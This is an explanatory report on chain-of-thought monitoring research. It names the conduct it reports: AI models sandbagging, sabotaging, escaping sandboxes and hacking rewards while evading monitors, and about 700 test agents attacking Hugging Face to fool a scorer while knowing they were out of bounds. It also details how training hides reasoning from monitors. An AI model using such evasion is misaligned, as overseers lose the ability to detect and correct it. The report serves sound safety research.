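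After the model had finished, OpenAI also asked it a follow-up question, such as whether it had done something "sketchy". Monitors improved when they could read the model's thinking about this question, especially if it had thought little the first time, but improved less when they could read only its reply. OpenAI concluded that models aren't forthcoming in their answers to the user but reveal more in their chains of thought, which is consistent with the comparisons of thinking and visible reasoning.

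All the monitors in these tests were OpenAI models, which may be better at reading the reasoning of other OpenAI models. Outsiders have had little freedom to check this. When METR tested monitors on GPT-5 transcripts with visible reasoning, it used only OpenAI monitors, at OpenAI's request.

### Where Astra's scores fell

OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra describes the same kinds of tests on Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A copy of Sol monitored both models.

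| What the monitor reads | Astra's average score compared with Sol's |
|---|---|
| Thinking only | Lower at most lengths, with a smaller gap when the thinking is long |
| Tool calls and answers only | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most lengths |

Most of the decline when monitors read only the thinking came from how little Astra wrote. Its chains of thought were shorter, more of them were empty or nearly empty, and they often left out or weakened the evidence the monitor needed. On three tests, the gap largely closed when the researchers compared long chains of thought of the same length. But users choose a level of effort rather than a number of tokens, and at medium effort Astra wrote much less than Sol and scored lower on almost every test.

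A developer should suspect displacement when evidence in the thinking falls while evidence in the actions rises. The diagnosis test with the patient's guess comes closest to a real case. The guess shifted Astra's diagnoses, but even in long chains of thought, Astra gave a rationale that seemed independent of it. Compared with Sol, Astra revealed less of this influence in its thinking but cited the guess more often in its final answers. That doesn't mean Astra worked out the diagnosis in the answer, since a model can acknowledge an influence after reaching a conclusion.

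Astra's answers were also more open on a test that gave it encoded hints to science questions, citing the hint more often than Sol's did. OpenAI counts this and the diagnosis result as clear improvements. The other three large gains on actions are less clearly improvements. In one sabotage test, both models leaked the same confidential company figures, but Astra hid them less skilfully, and OpenAI found no reduction in its intent to hide them. The other two gains came from the monitor's mistakes about Sol, and one of them rested mainly on two missed cases.

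Two further results suggest that moving reasoning elsewhere explains little of the overall decline. The full-context score fell, which wouldn't have happened if Astra had only moved its frank reasoning. OpenAI also found that Astra could do much more than earlier models without a chain of thought, including on tasks that require an immediate numeric answer, where it couldn't do the work in a tool call or a longer reply.

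Astra's wording also changed slightly. On the impossible coding tasks, Sol usually said openly that it was bypassing a constraint, whereas Astra often described the same workaround as normal modularisation. This resembles the late-fee agent's description of bringing a test "into line". OpenAI doesn't consider this proof of deliberate obfuscation, and attributes most of the gap on these tasks to where the monitor set the boundary between suspicious and innocent behaviour.

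### When Astra tries to avoid detection

The tests above let Astra write as it normally would. OpenAI also ran tests in which it pushed Astra to misbehave without getting caught.

| What Astra did | Monitor of the thinking | Monitor of the full transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotaged a replica of OpenAI's internal services | Missed Astra much more often than Sol | Missed almost none |
| Escaped from a deliberately flawed sandbox | Missed some runs, especially at low effort | Missed none |
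| Gave wrong answers on purpose in a multiple-choice test | Caught under 11% | Caught almost none |
| Did badly on purpose at software tasks | Caught none | Caught 2.1% |

The near-perfect result on sabotage came from a monitor that OpenAI set up to catch as much as possible, with little concern for false alarms. Even so, OpenAI published an example of Astra getting past a specialised monitor that read everything. OpenAI's production system is a more realistic test. It ranks the problems it finds and immediately alerts the security team only to those in the top rank. Astra sometimes kept its sabotage out of that rank, so staff could have learned of it later than necessary.

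The multiple-choice results are more worrying. Astra and Sol both lowered their accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9% when told to, or about 64 fewer correct answers on a 400-question test. A monitor that read only the thinking and looked specifically for sandbagging caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes, but on such a test it would catch at most about 7 of Astra's 64.

OpenAI then gave the full transcripts to the first layer of its production monitor, which looks for misalignment in general. It caught almost none of the sandbagging by either model. The specialised monitor had caught Sol's sandbagging by reading its thinking, so the production monitor had the evidence but did not flag it. A monitor therefore needs to be set up to look for the right behaviour as well as have access to the right text. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch covert sandbagging reliably.

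Tasks that required long written reasoning, such as the covert maths problems on which the monitor always caught Astra, gave the opposite result. OpenAI checked the thinking and the actions separately on those problems, because an agent might do the calculations in its tool calls and leave little in its thinking. The result is some of the best evidence that moving reasoning into tool calls doesn't hide it from a monitor that reads them, at least when the reasoning is long and the monitor knows what kind to look for.

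### How often agents escape when a monitor sees only actions

The December 2026 report by Taylor and colleagues covers monitors that have no access to the thinking. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news service, UK AISI had models try to leave a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked only what they did. In the sandbox with the weakest protection, these shares of attempts succeeded without setting off an alert:

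| Model | Successful escapes without an alert |
|---|---|
| Earlier models | Under 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, from Anthropic | 45% |
| DERWENT, a code name for the newest model tested | 32% |

UK AISI didn't disclose which company developed DERWENT. It tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with the safeguards turned off.

The percentages exclude runs in which a model refused to try. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs, so it made an attempt in 36 of every 100, and about 16 of those 36 attempts succeeded without an alert. The 45% is more relevant to concerns about a model that has already decided to escape, while the 16% better reflects how often Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed across the whole test. We can't make the same conversion for the earlier models without their refusal rates.

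The 45% counts attempts in which the model got out *and* avoided an alert. The other 55% includes attempts that failed, so the figure doesn't show what share of escapes the monitor missed. Suppose an older model gets out in 30 of 100 attempts and a newer one in 90, and the monitor misses half of the escapes by each. The reported rate would rise from 15% to 45%, although the monitor was equally good at detecting both. Some of the actual increase may also come from models getting better at hacking rather than at hiding it. 凤凰网科技 doesn't give the number of runs either, so it's hard to know whether the difference between 45% and 32% means much.

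The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. This fits the idea that a long scheme leaves more evidence, though here the evidence was in the commands, not in written reasoning. An escape that takes only a few ordinary-looking steps gives a monitor little to notice if it can't read the agent's reasoning. This may explain why OpenAI's full-context monitor caught every sandbox escape by Astra while UK AISI's action-only monitor missed many by Mythos 5.2. But the two organisations used different models, sandboxes and monitors, so the comparison is only suggestive.

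Outside evaluators can end up monitoring only a model's actions, even when they planned to read summaries of its reasoning too. During its tests of Astra, UK AISI found that OpenAI's interface sometimes failed to return these summaries. On long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of them were missing. UK AISI warned that this could undermine the monitoring it plans to use in its own cybersecurity evaluations.

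### Which misbehaviour shows up in actions

UK AISI wants monitoring to catch mistakes, unauthorised actions and unapproved strategies. For many mistakes and unauthorised actions, the reason hardly matters. If an agent deletes a customer's database, a monitor can raise an alarm from the command alone.

OpenAI similarly expects action-only monitors to catch many highly destructive actions. In one of its tests, Astra attacked a decoy the company had planted. Some of the successful attacks had no written thinking, because Astra wrote less when told that a monitor was reading its thoughts. A full-context monitor still caught every attack, since the commands alone were incriminating.

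Deliberate underperformance leaves no such trace. A wrong answer to a chemistry question looks the same whether the model didn't know the right one or chose not to give it. OpenAI could identify the deliberate mistakes in its experiment because it also had answers from a run in which the model was trying. An evaluator testing a new model has no such answers for comparison if the model underperforms every time.

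The same problem affects sabotage that looks like poor work. An agent helping with safety research could deliberately choose a weak experiment or ignore a bug, but honest researchers also run weak experiments and miss bugs, so one such mistake is little evidence of sabotage. A pattern across many projects would be stronger evidence, especially if the mistakes always favoured the same conclusion, but a monitor that reads one transcript at a time would miss it.

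Bias is also hard to detect from a single answer. One test in *Monitoring Monitorability* gives a model stored notes about a user, with or without details such as gender, and asks for advice on topics such as personal finance. Each recommendation may look reasonable, and the bias appears only when researchers compare the advice given to otherwise identical users. A monitor that reads the model's thinking could suspect bias without that comparison, provided the model mentions the user's gender as a reason for its advice.

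A developer could deal with the late-fee agent, whatever its reasons, by requiring a person to approve every change to a test. No similar rule exists for sandbagging, because a developer can't prohibit wrong answers.

### What developers have to report

In April 2026, Guan and colleagues committed OpenAI to reporting monitorability results in the system cards of future frontier reasoning models for as long as chain-of-thought monitoring remains an important part of its safety strategy. The company also added results to the cards of several older models, including o3 and GPT-5. It released most of its datasets and the code for calculating g-mean² so that other developers could report comparable scores, but withheld some tests that use private or restricted data.

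Published monitorability scores are useful only if models can't manipulate them. OpenAI tested this by asking Astra to make itself easier or harder to monitor on the impossible coding tasks. Astra made itself harder to monitor, but not easier. This is mildly reassuring, because a model could mislead its developer about how well monitoring works by raising its score during testing. But a model could also behave normally in tests and become harder to monitor later, which this experiment doesn't rule out.

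OpenAI released Astra despite the fall in its scores, and justified this partly by pointing to alignment tests in which Astra respected security and safety restrictions more often than Sol did. At launch, it also extended full-context monitoring to all outside use of Astra that involves tools. But it warned that if later models showed similar declines, it would probably soon be much less confident that it could detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

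OpenAI says it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations. The system card gives no figure for the limit and doesn't specify which type of monitor it applies to. The type of monitor matters because Astra became easier to monitor from its actions but harder to monitor from its thinking, so it would have counted as an improvement under a limit based on actions alone. OpenAI could also exceed the limit under this exception if it can rely on something else, such as monitoring the network's activations or training models to confess.

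Companies that sign the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to send the EU's AI Office a safety report on each of their most capable models. One of the code's examples of what a report may include is a chain of thought that has become less legible to people, because this affects how well safeguards work. The code doesn't set a minimum monitorability score.

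## How training moves reasoning in or out of view

When a monitor detects a model planning to cheat, the developer can penalise the plan during training. OpenAI tried this on a coding agent, and the plans disappeared from the agent's reasoning while much of the cheating continued. Training can also change a model's reasoning when developers grade only its answers, or when they grade its reasoning by mistake.

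### Penalising the stated intention

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) describes how OpenAI used GPT-4o, an older model, to monitor a stronger one during its training on coding tasks. The stronger model had found two ways to pass without doing the work, either ending the program before all the tests had run or making the tests skip themselves. Simple text searches could find both tricks afterwards, so the researchers knew how many instances GPT-4o had missed.

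| What GPT-4o read | Caught ending the program early | Caught skipping tests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| The full transcript, with the thinking | 93% | 97% | 95% |

The monitor worked so well that the researchers tried making it part of the reward. They trained a weaker agent on tasks where it could edit the tests but was instructed not to. A run counted as cheating if the code passed with the agent's edits to the tests but failed without them. The late-fee agent took the same shortcut. In this experiment, the monitor read only the agent's thinking.

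With no penalty, the agent cheated openly, and more often as training went on. By halfway through, the monitor caught nearly every case. A second agent earned its reward only if it passed the tests without setting off the monitor. It cheated less and wrote more genuine solutions, but it still cheated at a substantial rate, and the monitor caught almost none of it. In a typical run, the second agent considers a few possible fixes in its thinking and mentions some functions to check, then rewrites a test so that it always passes.

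The penalty helped early in training, when the second agent solved more tasks honestly than the first and cheated no more often. A developer who knew the true rate of cheating could stop training then and keep the benefit. But Baker and colleagues knew that rate only because they had built the tasks to reveal it. On ordinary tasks, a developer would see the alarms stop but couldn't tell whether the agent had stopped cheating or learned to hide it.

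A full-context monitor would have been more likely to catch this cheat, since the edit to the test is in the tool call. The cheat was also very easy, and Baker and colleagues think more complicated hacks may be much harder to perform without explicit reasoning, though they expect models to get better at this.

*When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* reproduces the effect on open models in two coding and test environments built to tempt them, so it isn't limited to OpenAI's systems. The habit can also spread to new tasks. In the clearest examples from four training runs, Qwen3-4B learned to hack without mentioning it, then did the same on tasks it hadn't been trained on, including one about flattery in medical advice.

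Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon on a small training run in which the reward depended partly on visible thoughts. The run was not part of any production model. The share of reward hacks that happened silently rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% at the end, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by a relative 26%.

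If the number of hacks rose by that same 26%, then 1,000 hacks at the start would have become 1,260 by the end. Silent hacks would have risen from 112 to about 459, while openly described ones would have fallen only from 888 to about 801. The model would still have written about most of its hacks, but a reader of its thoughts would have missed about four times as many as before. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the thoughts, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, so the pressure on the thoughts is the likely cause of the change.

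### How a penalty on the answer reaches the thinking

These results support grading only the tool calls and answers, which researchers call output supervision. But Baker and colleagues warned that even output supervision could affect the reasoning, because the same network produces the reasoning and the outputs.

lukemarks, jacob_drori and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)*, found this effect in a small experiment. They penalised a model for admitting in its output that it had used a certain kind of cheat, and the model stopped mentioning the cheat in its reasoning as well. Nothing in the reward depended on the reasoning.

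The standard mathematics of reinforcement learning explains how this can happen. Let T be the reward for completing the task and P the penalty for what the output admits. After each attempt, training changes the network's weights roughly in proportion to

(T − P) × ∇ log p(thinking) + (T − P) × ∇ log p(output given thinking)

Each ∇ term is the direction to move the weights to make that piece of text more likely. Training makes both pieces more likely when T − P is high compared with other attempts, and less likely when it is low.

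The penalty appears in the first term even though the grader never saw the thinking. Suppose an agent earns 1 point on every attempt by cheating, but loses 1 point if its answer admits the cheat. It admits the cheat 80% of the time after frank thinking and 20% of the time after bland thinking. Attempts with frank thinking then average 0.2 points and those with bland thinking average 0.8, so training makes bland thinking more common. The researchers call this *conditional* spillover.

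*Parametric* spillover comes from the second term. Training the model to write safer-looking answers changes weights it also uses to write its thinking, so the thinking may look safer too.

Each route has a possible remedy. The first, which the researchers call *reward targeting*, removes P from the first term so that the penalty no longer rewards bland thinking. The second, which they call *mind and face*, has one model write the thinking and a separate model write the output. This stops the second route because the two models don't share weights.

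Later in 2025, the same team tested both remedies on three tasks, averaging ten training runs for each result:

- **Reading the answer from the checker.** Qwen3-8B had to solve a puzzle in a terminal, but the correct answer was random, so the only reliable way to get it was to read the script that checked it. The penalty applied to outputs that mentioned doing so.
- **Using a hint.** Qwen3-4B answered questions whose correct answers were also random, with a hint that gave the answer. The penalty applied to outputs that mentioned the hint.
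- **Factoring a derivative.** A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model had to factor the derivative of a polynomial. The penalty applied to outputs containing the derivative in fully expanded form.

In the first two tasks, the models kept getting the answer from the script or the hint but mentioned it much less in their thinking. A monitor reading that thinking would have become worse at detecting where the answers came from, although nobody had trained the models against the monitor.

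The third result is different, as a reader of the work pointed out. The researchers had defined writing the expanded derivative as the bad behaviour, so when it vanished from the model's thinking, the model had by that definition stopped doing it. The team agreed that this was a large change in how the model reasoned, caused by a penalty on its output, and not a case of hidden misbehaviour.

Together, the two remedies removed the spillover in the terminal task and brought back most of the expanded derivatives in another, with little or no loss of reward. On the hint task, each remedy kept the thinking informative but lowered the reward, and using both brought the reward close to zero. Using separate models could also be a large change for a developer whose agents switch between thinking and acting hundreds of times in a task.

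Rohin Shah, one of the Google DeepMind researchers who measured opaque serial depth, objected that the cheat in the first experiment probably took little or no reasoning, and that with only one task the model could learn tricks specific to it. The later experiments partly answer the second objection. The first still stands, because reading a hint is the easiest way to cheat. The experimenters accept this, and don't claim that a model would drop reasoning it needs. Their models left out steps they could do without writing them down, or misreported which method they had used.

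A KL penalty may have a similar effect. Developers often add one during training to discourage the model from straying too far from the word choices of the model it started as. Golechha, Black and Bloom, researchers at UK AISI, told models about weaknesses in a coding environment and asked the models not to exploit these, but they learned to exploit them anyway. The model's reasoning misrepresented its hacking in a run with a KL penalty, but not in a run without one.

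One possible reason is that the original model would rarely write out a plan to break an explicit rule, so each sentence that states such a plan adds to the KL penalty. A short hack surrounded by bland reasoning would add less. Two runs can't establish this, but if it held up, developers who use KL penalties to keep training stable could be discouraging frank reasoning without realizing it.

### Following instructions about the thinking

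In all these experiments, training changed what a model tended to write. A model might also change its reasoning deliberately, in response to a request or to information that a monitor is reading it. Researchers call a model's ability to follow instructions about its own reasoning *CoT controllability*.

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March 2026, reports the study in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely followed constraints on its thinking. The test has more than 13,000 tasks, each with one instruction about the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or adding a given word to every sentence. The score is the share of chains of thought in which the model followed the instruction.

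The 13 models in the study scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. They often noticed in their reasoning that they were breaking the rule, then kept breaking it. Telling them someone was monitoring them raised their scores slightly. An automated search for better prompts also raised their scores, but the gains mostly disappeared on new kinds of instruction.

Larger models had somewhat more control over their reasoning, and models had less when they reasoned for longer. Reinforcement learning also reduced this control. OLMo, an open 7-billion-parameter model, lost more than 90% of its score for this control while training on maths. So in March 2026, a developer could hope that scaling up reinforcement learning would make reasoning harder to manipulate.

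That hope didn't last long. According to the news site Forkast, controllability, the share of such instructions a model obeys, rose from 16.1% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% in GPT-6 Astra. Cheng found that an older Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had more control than any current model. Nobody had noticed because the test didn't exist when Google released the model. The low scores in the March study may therefore have depended partly on which 13 models OpenAI tested.

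Obeying a rule about lowercase letters is very different from hiding a plan. A model could score 100% because it is very obedient, and such a model might be the least likely to sabotage anything. For this reason, OpenAI calls the test a practical proxy. The ideal test would check whether a model with bad goals of its own could keep them out of its reasoning.

Transformer, a publication that covers AI, reports that when researchers told models to answer one question while reasoning about something else, only Astra succeeded. To do this, a model has to keep its written reasoning on the wrong subject while solving the real problem without writing about it. Astra's gains in silent reasoning would help it solve the real problem this way, so a developer who tracked only controllability could underestimate how much had changed. OpenAI wrote that Astra's control "reduces the trustworthiness of CoT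 for detecting model alignment."

OpenAI's November 2026 finding that reinforcement learning can increase controllability can be consistent with its March result, which seems to show the opposite. OLMo trained on maths, where a correct answer earns the full reward however the reasoning is worded, so training did not reward it for keeping its reasoning in line with instructions. A commercial model's training also includes many tasks that reward following instructions exactly. The model might apply that skill to its reasoning too, through the same shared weights that let a penalty on answers affect the reasoning.

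OpenAI also found that model-generated data can raise controllability. Developers often start a new model's training on text that earlier models wrote, including chains of thought. If an earlier model had learned tidy, controlled reasoning, the new model would imitate it before its own reinforcement learning began. A developer could then never grade the new model's thinking and still get some of the effects of grading it.

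### Grading the reasoning by accident

Most leading developers say they try not to reward or penalise a model's thinking, but they haven't always managed it. A modern model trains on tasks from many teams, and each team writes code that passes the model's attempts to a grader. If one team forgets to remove the thinking first, it may affect the score.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* collects three cases from Anthropic's reports. In the largest, a technical error exposed the reasoning in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error in Opus 4.6's training, which Anthropic had already found, affected fewer than one in 10,000 samples, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic also exposed the reasoning of an earlier model, Opus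 4, apparently because it hadn't decided whether to avoid this.

Redwood Research thinks the larger error should have been easy to find. Someone who knew what to look for could have read the exact input to the grader in 100 random episodes. If 8% of episodes have the fault, the chance that all 100 look fine is 0.92^100, or about 0.02%. The same check would catch a fault that affects one episode in 10,000 only about 1% of the time. For rare faults, Redwood Research suggests an automatic test that changes only the thinking in a finished attempt and checks whether the score changes.

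OpenAI built an automated system to detect when reinforcement learning had accidentally graded a model's chain of thought, and it found some cases. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Thinking, several Instant models and two mini models, but not GPT-5.5, according to *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*. OpenAI compared monitorability and found no clear reduction, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

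Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* largely accepts this. The reviewer estimated that OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused. The small effect makes sense because every attempt that triggered the monitor in the 2025 experiment lost its reward, whereas an accidental grader reads the thinking in some tasks, and its scores may not depend on what the thinking contains.

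Accidents may matter less than ordinary training. Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt guesses that Claude models write out much less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models, and that the accidents are not the main reason. He thinks Claude doesn't distinguish strongly between its thinking and its output, and sometimes thinks in the output. Training grades the output, so it also grades the thinking Claude does there.

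If Greenblatt is right, reasoning can be displaced first and suppressed afterwards, and the blurred boundary Pachocki describes could allow something similar at OpenAI. Greenblatt presents his claim as a guess. The spillover experiments make it plausible but did not test it on Claude.

### Training for more informative reasoning

Training can also make reasoning easier to monitor, sometimes unintentionally. Anthropic's 2025 study found that models became more likely to mention planted cues early in reinforcement learning, but the improvement then levelled off. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, tested when this happens by training two small reasoning models on maths, code, science, instruction-following tasks or a mixture. They rewarded only correct answers and the right format. Another model then read the reasoning, mostly to judge whether a hint had influenced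 the answer.

The table gives each model's best g-mean² score, which is a monitor's catch rate multiplied by the share of innocent runs it doesn't flag.

| Training data | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following only | 0.603 | 0.388 |
| Maths, code and science | 0.542 | 0.420 |
| All four kinds together | 0.633 | 0.500 |
| Maths, code and science, then instruction following | 0.639 | 0.566 |

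Adding instruction-following tasks improved both models, whether the researchers mixed them in or saved them for the end. The last row had an advantage, though, because those models trained for 1,200 steps and the others for 800. Most of the gains came in the first 300 steps. With maths alone, the score rose by 0.11 in that period and later slipped back by 0.04. (These figures probably exaggerate the contrast, since the researchers measured the early gain at its highest point, and the highest of several noisy scores tends to be a lucky one.)

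Training on a subject didn't reliably make models easier to monitor in that subject. After training on science, Qwen3-4B became slightly harder to monitor on science and considerably harder to monitor on code and on a sandbagging test. Getting better at the tasks didn't reliably help either, and in some subjects, scores for ability and monitorability moved in opposite directions.

Xiong and colleagues link the gains to two changes inside the models. Their responses became less varied, and they paid more attention to the prompt. Their answers didn't depend any more on the written reasoning than before. This makes the gains look less significant, because a model that attends more closely to its prompt will mention a hint in the prompt more often. It might not mention a motive that is absent from the prompt any more often.

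Instruction-following data improved monitorability here, but it could also have a drawback. If it teaches models to follow instructions about their reasoning, it would raise controllability. Xiong and colleagues measured only monitorability, so someone would have to run both tests on the same models to find out.

Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, try to improve monitorability directly. They add a stage after normal training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the output that follows it. The measure is mutual information, which for each prompt is the average of

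log₂ [ p(output given prompt and thinking) / p(output given prompt) ]

Suppose an agent repairs the code half the time and edits the test the other half. If its thinking looks the same in both cases, the odds stay at 50:50 after reading it, so it provides log₂(0.5/0.5), or 0 bits, of information about the action. If the thinking always shows which the agent will do, it provides log₂(1/0.5), or 1 bit. If it correctly predicts the action 90% of the time, it provides about 0.53 bits on average.

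The reward needs no monitor and no labels for good or bad behaviour. The agent therefore has no particular monitor to fool, and it isn't punished for a frank plan to cheat, which is the kind of thinking that scores well.

Bakker and Anwar tested the method on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor after training, and monitorability improved in all three. One model had been trained to shorten its chain of thought, one had been trained against a monitor, and one had been further trained on synthetic documents. On models whose reasoning had not been made harder to monitor, the method helped monitors and probes predict unsafe responses and made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer. In earlier experiments, the same kind of reward prevented obfuscation even while the model was being trained against a monitor.

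A weakness of mutual information is that it can be high even when a human can't interpret the thinking. A model that began its thinking with "Okay" before every cheat and "Right" before every honest repair would score the full bit. The results with monitors suggest that the models didn't do this, but stronger training might produce such a code. The measure also rewards thinking that predicts what the model will do, even if it doesn't explain why.

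A theoretical result suggests that any method of this kind will have a drawback. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) studies the strange, apparently nonsensical wording that appears in some models' reasoning. When a program checks only the final answer, any wording that leads to the right answer earns the same reward, and the paper proves that the wording can then drift without limit. Unlimited drift isn't possible when a model is trained to imitate given text. In experiments, drift appeared when models learned reasoning that the base model couldn't already do.

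The paper also proves that limiting the drift limits the reward a model can expect. It concludes that developers of the most capable models can't make reasoning more monitorable during this kind of training without losing some performance. Bakker and Anwar add their reward in a separate stage afterwards, which could restore some monitorability but doesn't obviously avoid the loss of performance. A model that relied on strange wording for its hardest problems might solve fewer of them once it had to write plainly.

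### Suppressed or moved?

In these experiments, training made reasoning more or less frank where it already appeared. None of them shows training moving reasoning out of an available thinking block and into tool calls or answers.

In the 2025 experiment, the monitor read only the agent's thinking, so the agent could have moved its plan into a code comment without penalty. Baker and colleagues instead describe an agent that wrote harmless-looking thoughts and then performed hacks that it "did not explicitly reason about." Editing a test is so simple that the agent didn't need to write the plan anywhere.

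Training has led models to reason in their answers when the thinking block was closed, as in the Qwen3 experiments by Zhu and colleagues. This result may not carry over to an agent with a working thinking block.

Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026), in *CoT-Proxy*, come closer, although their aim was to help small models learn from the best closed models, whose reasoning is hidden. They trained a student on a teacher's actions with the student's thinking block left empty. In one version, they placed short summaries of the teacher's reasoning after the empty block, so the training text itself contained reasoning outside the thinking block.

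Qwen3-4B's success rate on AppWorld, a set of tasks that involve operating everyday apps, rose from 7% to 18% when it was trained on a larger Qwen model's actions, and to 35% when the summaries were included. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the teacher, it reached 48%. But although the student had been trained with an empty thinking block, it filled the block with reasoning in its own style when the researchers turned thinking back on, while acting like the teacher.

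This is mildly reassuring about displacement, but it raises another concern. The student learned what to do from the teacher but kept its own way of thinking. If a teacher's actions had included subtle cheating, the student might have copied the cheating while its thinking still sounded as honest as it did before training. Kopiczko and colleagues didn't test this.

A direct test of displacement would combine parts of these experiments. Researchers could penalise suspicious reasoning in the thinking block, grade the tool calls only on whether they complete the task, and choose a form of cheating that the model can't carry out without written working. The serial-depth argument implies that the model would then have to stop cheating, disguise its working or put it in the tool calls. The researchers could count how often it did each. Since the original experiment now works on open models, people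 outside the big companies could run this test.

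## Inferring intentions from a transcript

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a hacking test in which an agent must exploit a known weakness in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. An investigation that METR published in August, based largely on reading the agents' chains of thought, found that they had a main motive other than stealing the test's answers. Stealing the answers had been the obvious explanation. The newsletter Platformer believed it at first, and so did one of the later investigators, as Cotra (2026) recalls in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

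METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) grades such incidents by how far an agent knowingly went beyond what its user intended, and by what it did to avoid detection. A log of commands can prove that an agent broke into a server, but rarely that the agent knew this was off limits.

### The records METR had

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Their main records were about 1,300 transcripts with the raw chain of thought, many of them millions of tokens long, and the contents of an unauthorised message board that the agents had set up in a store of software packages. The board held about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. The investigators also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers.

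To check how complete the transcripts were, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had posted each one. They found it for 93. They estimate that the transcripts cover a little over 90% of what the agents did on the board in the week they studied.

The investigators couldn't run the main model, an internal research model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it. This ruled out the most direct test of a motive, which is to put the model back in the same situation, change one detail and see whether it still attacks. In July, METR had called for investigations into the motives behind serious incidents and how training and deployment produce those motives, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The agreement with OpenAI did not cover the role of training.

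### What the thinking blocks added

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could produce the right answer to any task. They then spent days on elaborate schemes and attacked another company, which makes little sense if they only wanted answers.

The agents' reasoning shows why they wanted Hugging Face's private data. They had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that a scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't obtained the flag in the intended way. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve that way, so they hoped the data would help them learn how the scorer worked and fool it. But OpenAI wasn't running this check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

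The agents discussed the scorer on the board too, so the messages alone would have revealed part of this. To find out why individual agents joined the attack, the investigators had an AI model analyse the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
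| Finding a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring opportunistically | 44 |
| Following an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program it had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The first two counts are too close to show which motive mattered more, so the model also chose a primary motive for each agent. It chose the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or other attempts for about 30%. The two motives overlap, since an agent might read another agent's attempt to learn how the scorer had handled it.

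The agents' later behaviour gives this conclusion some support. Activity against Hugging Face fell after the attack had produced no useful information about the scorer, and one important coordinator seemed to lose interest when its helpers found no link to the test. But many agents also stopped running at the same moment, for reasons the investigators don't know, and that would have reduced activity anyway.

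The chains of thought also contained evidence that the agents knew they were out of bounds. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." An agent that mistakenly thought Hugging Face was part of the test could have run the same commands. In the samples they examined for this, the investigators found no agent that had concluded the attack was an intended part of its task.

They also searched for agents that had considered telling a human what was happening. They found between three and six, and none of them told a human. When an agent doesn't raise the alarm, its actions alone don't show whether it considered doing so.

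The agents' motive affects what a developer should fix. If the agents had wanted answers, better protection for the answer files might have helped. Since they seem to have wanted to fool a scorer, and many had impossible tasks, removing those tasks might help more. Identifying motives is therefore useful, which is a reasonable reply to the complaint that any talk of them is "dangerous anthropomorphism". *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public* describes and rejects that complaint.

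### How confident the investigators were

The investigators call their answers preliminary. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, and the same model ran about 5% of the agents in the incident. Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check the model's classification of motives in detail.

They found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, its write-up didn't make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. They noticed no outright lies but couldn't rule them out, and they worry that Sol's summaries made the agents look better than they were.

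Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote afterwards that the team had reached a pretty good overall understanding of the agents' reasoning on some important topics, but that until almost the end it had missed parts of the story it now considers essential. It seems safe to conclude that nearly all the agents in the sample were interested in the scorer, since many labels would have to be wrong to change that. The 60% and 30% figures are much less certain because they depend on a judgement about which of several stated reasons came first.

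Readers raised further objections in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*. OpenAI had set the dates and agreed on the questions, and it could redact non-public information. One reader pointed out that using a model implicated in the incident to read the transcripts would fail badly if the models were colluding. OpenAI also limited the published report to thirty verbatim excerpts of reasoning, so outsiders have to rely on paraphrases for the rest. The investigators say OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

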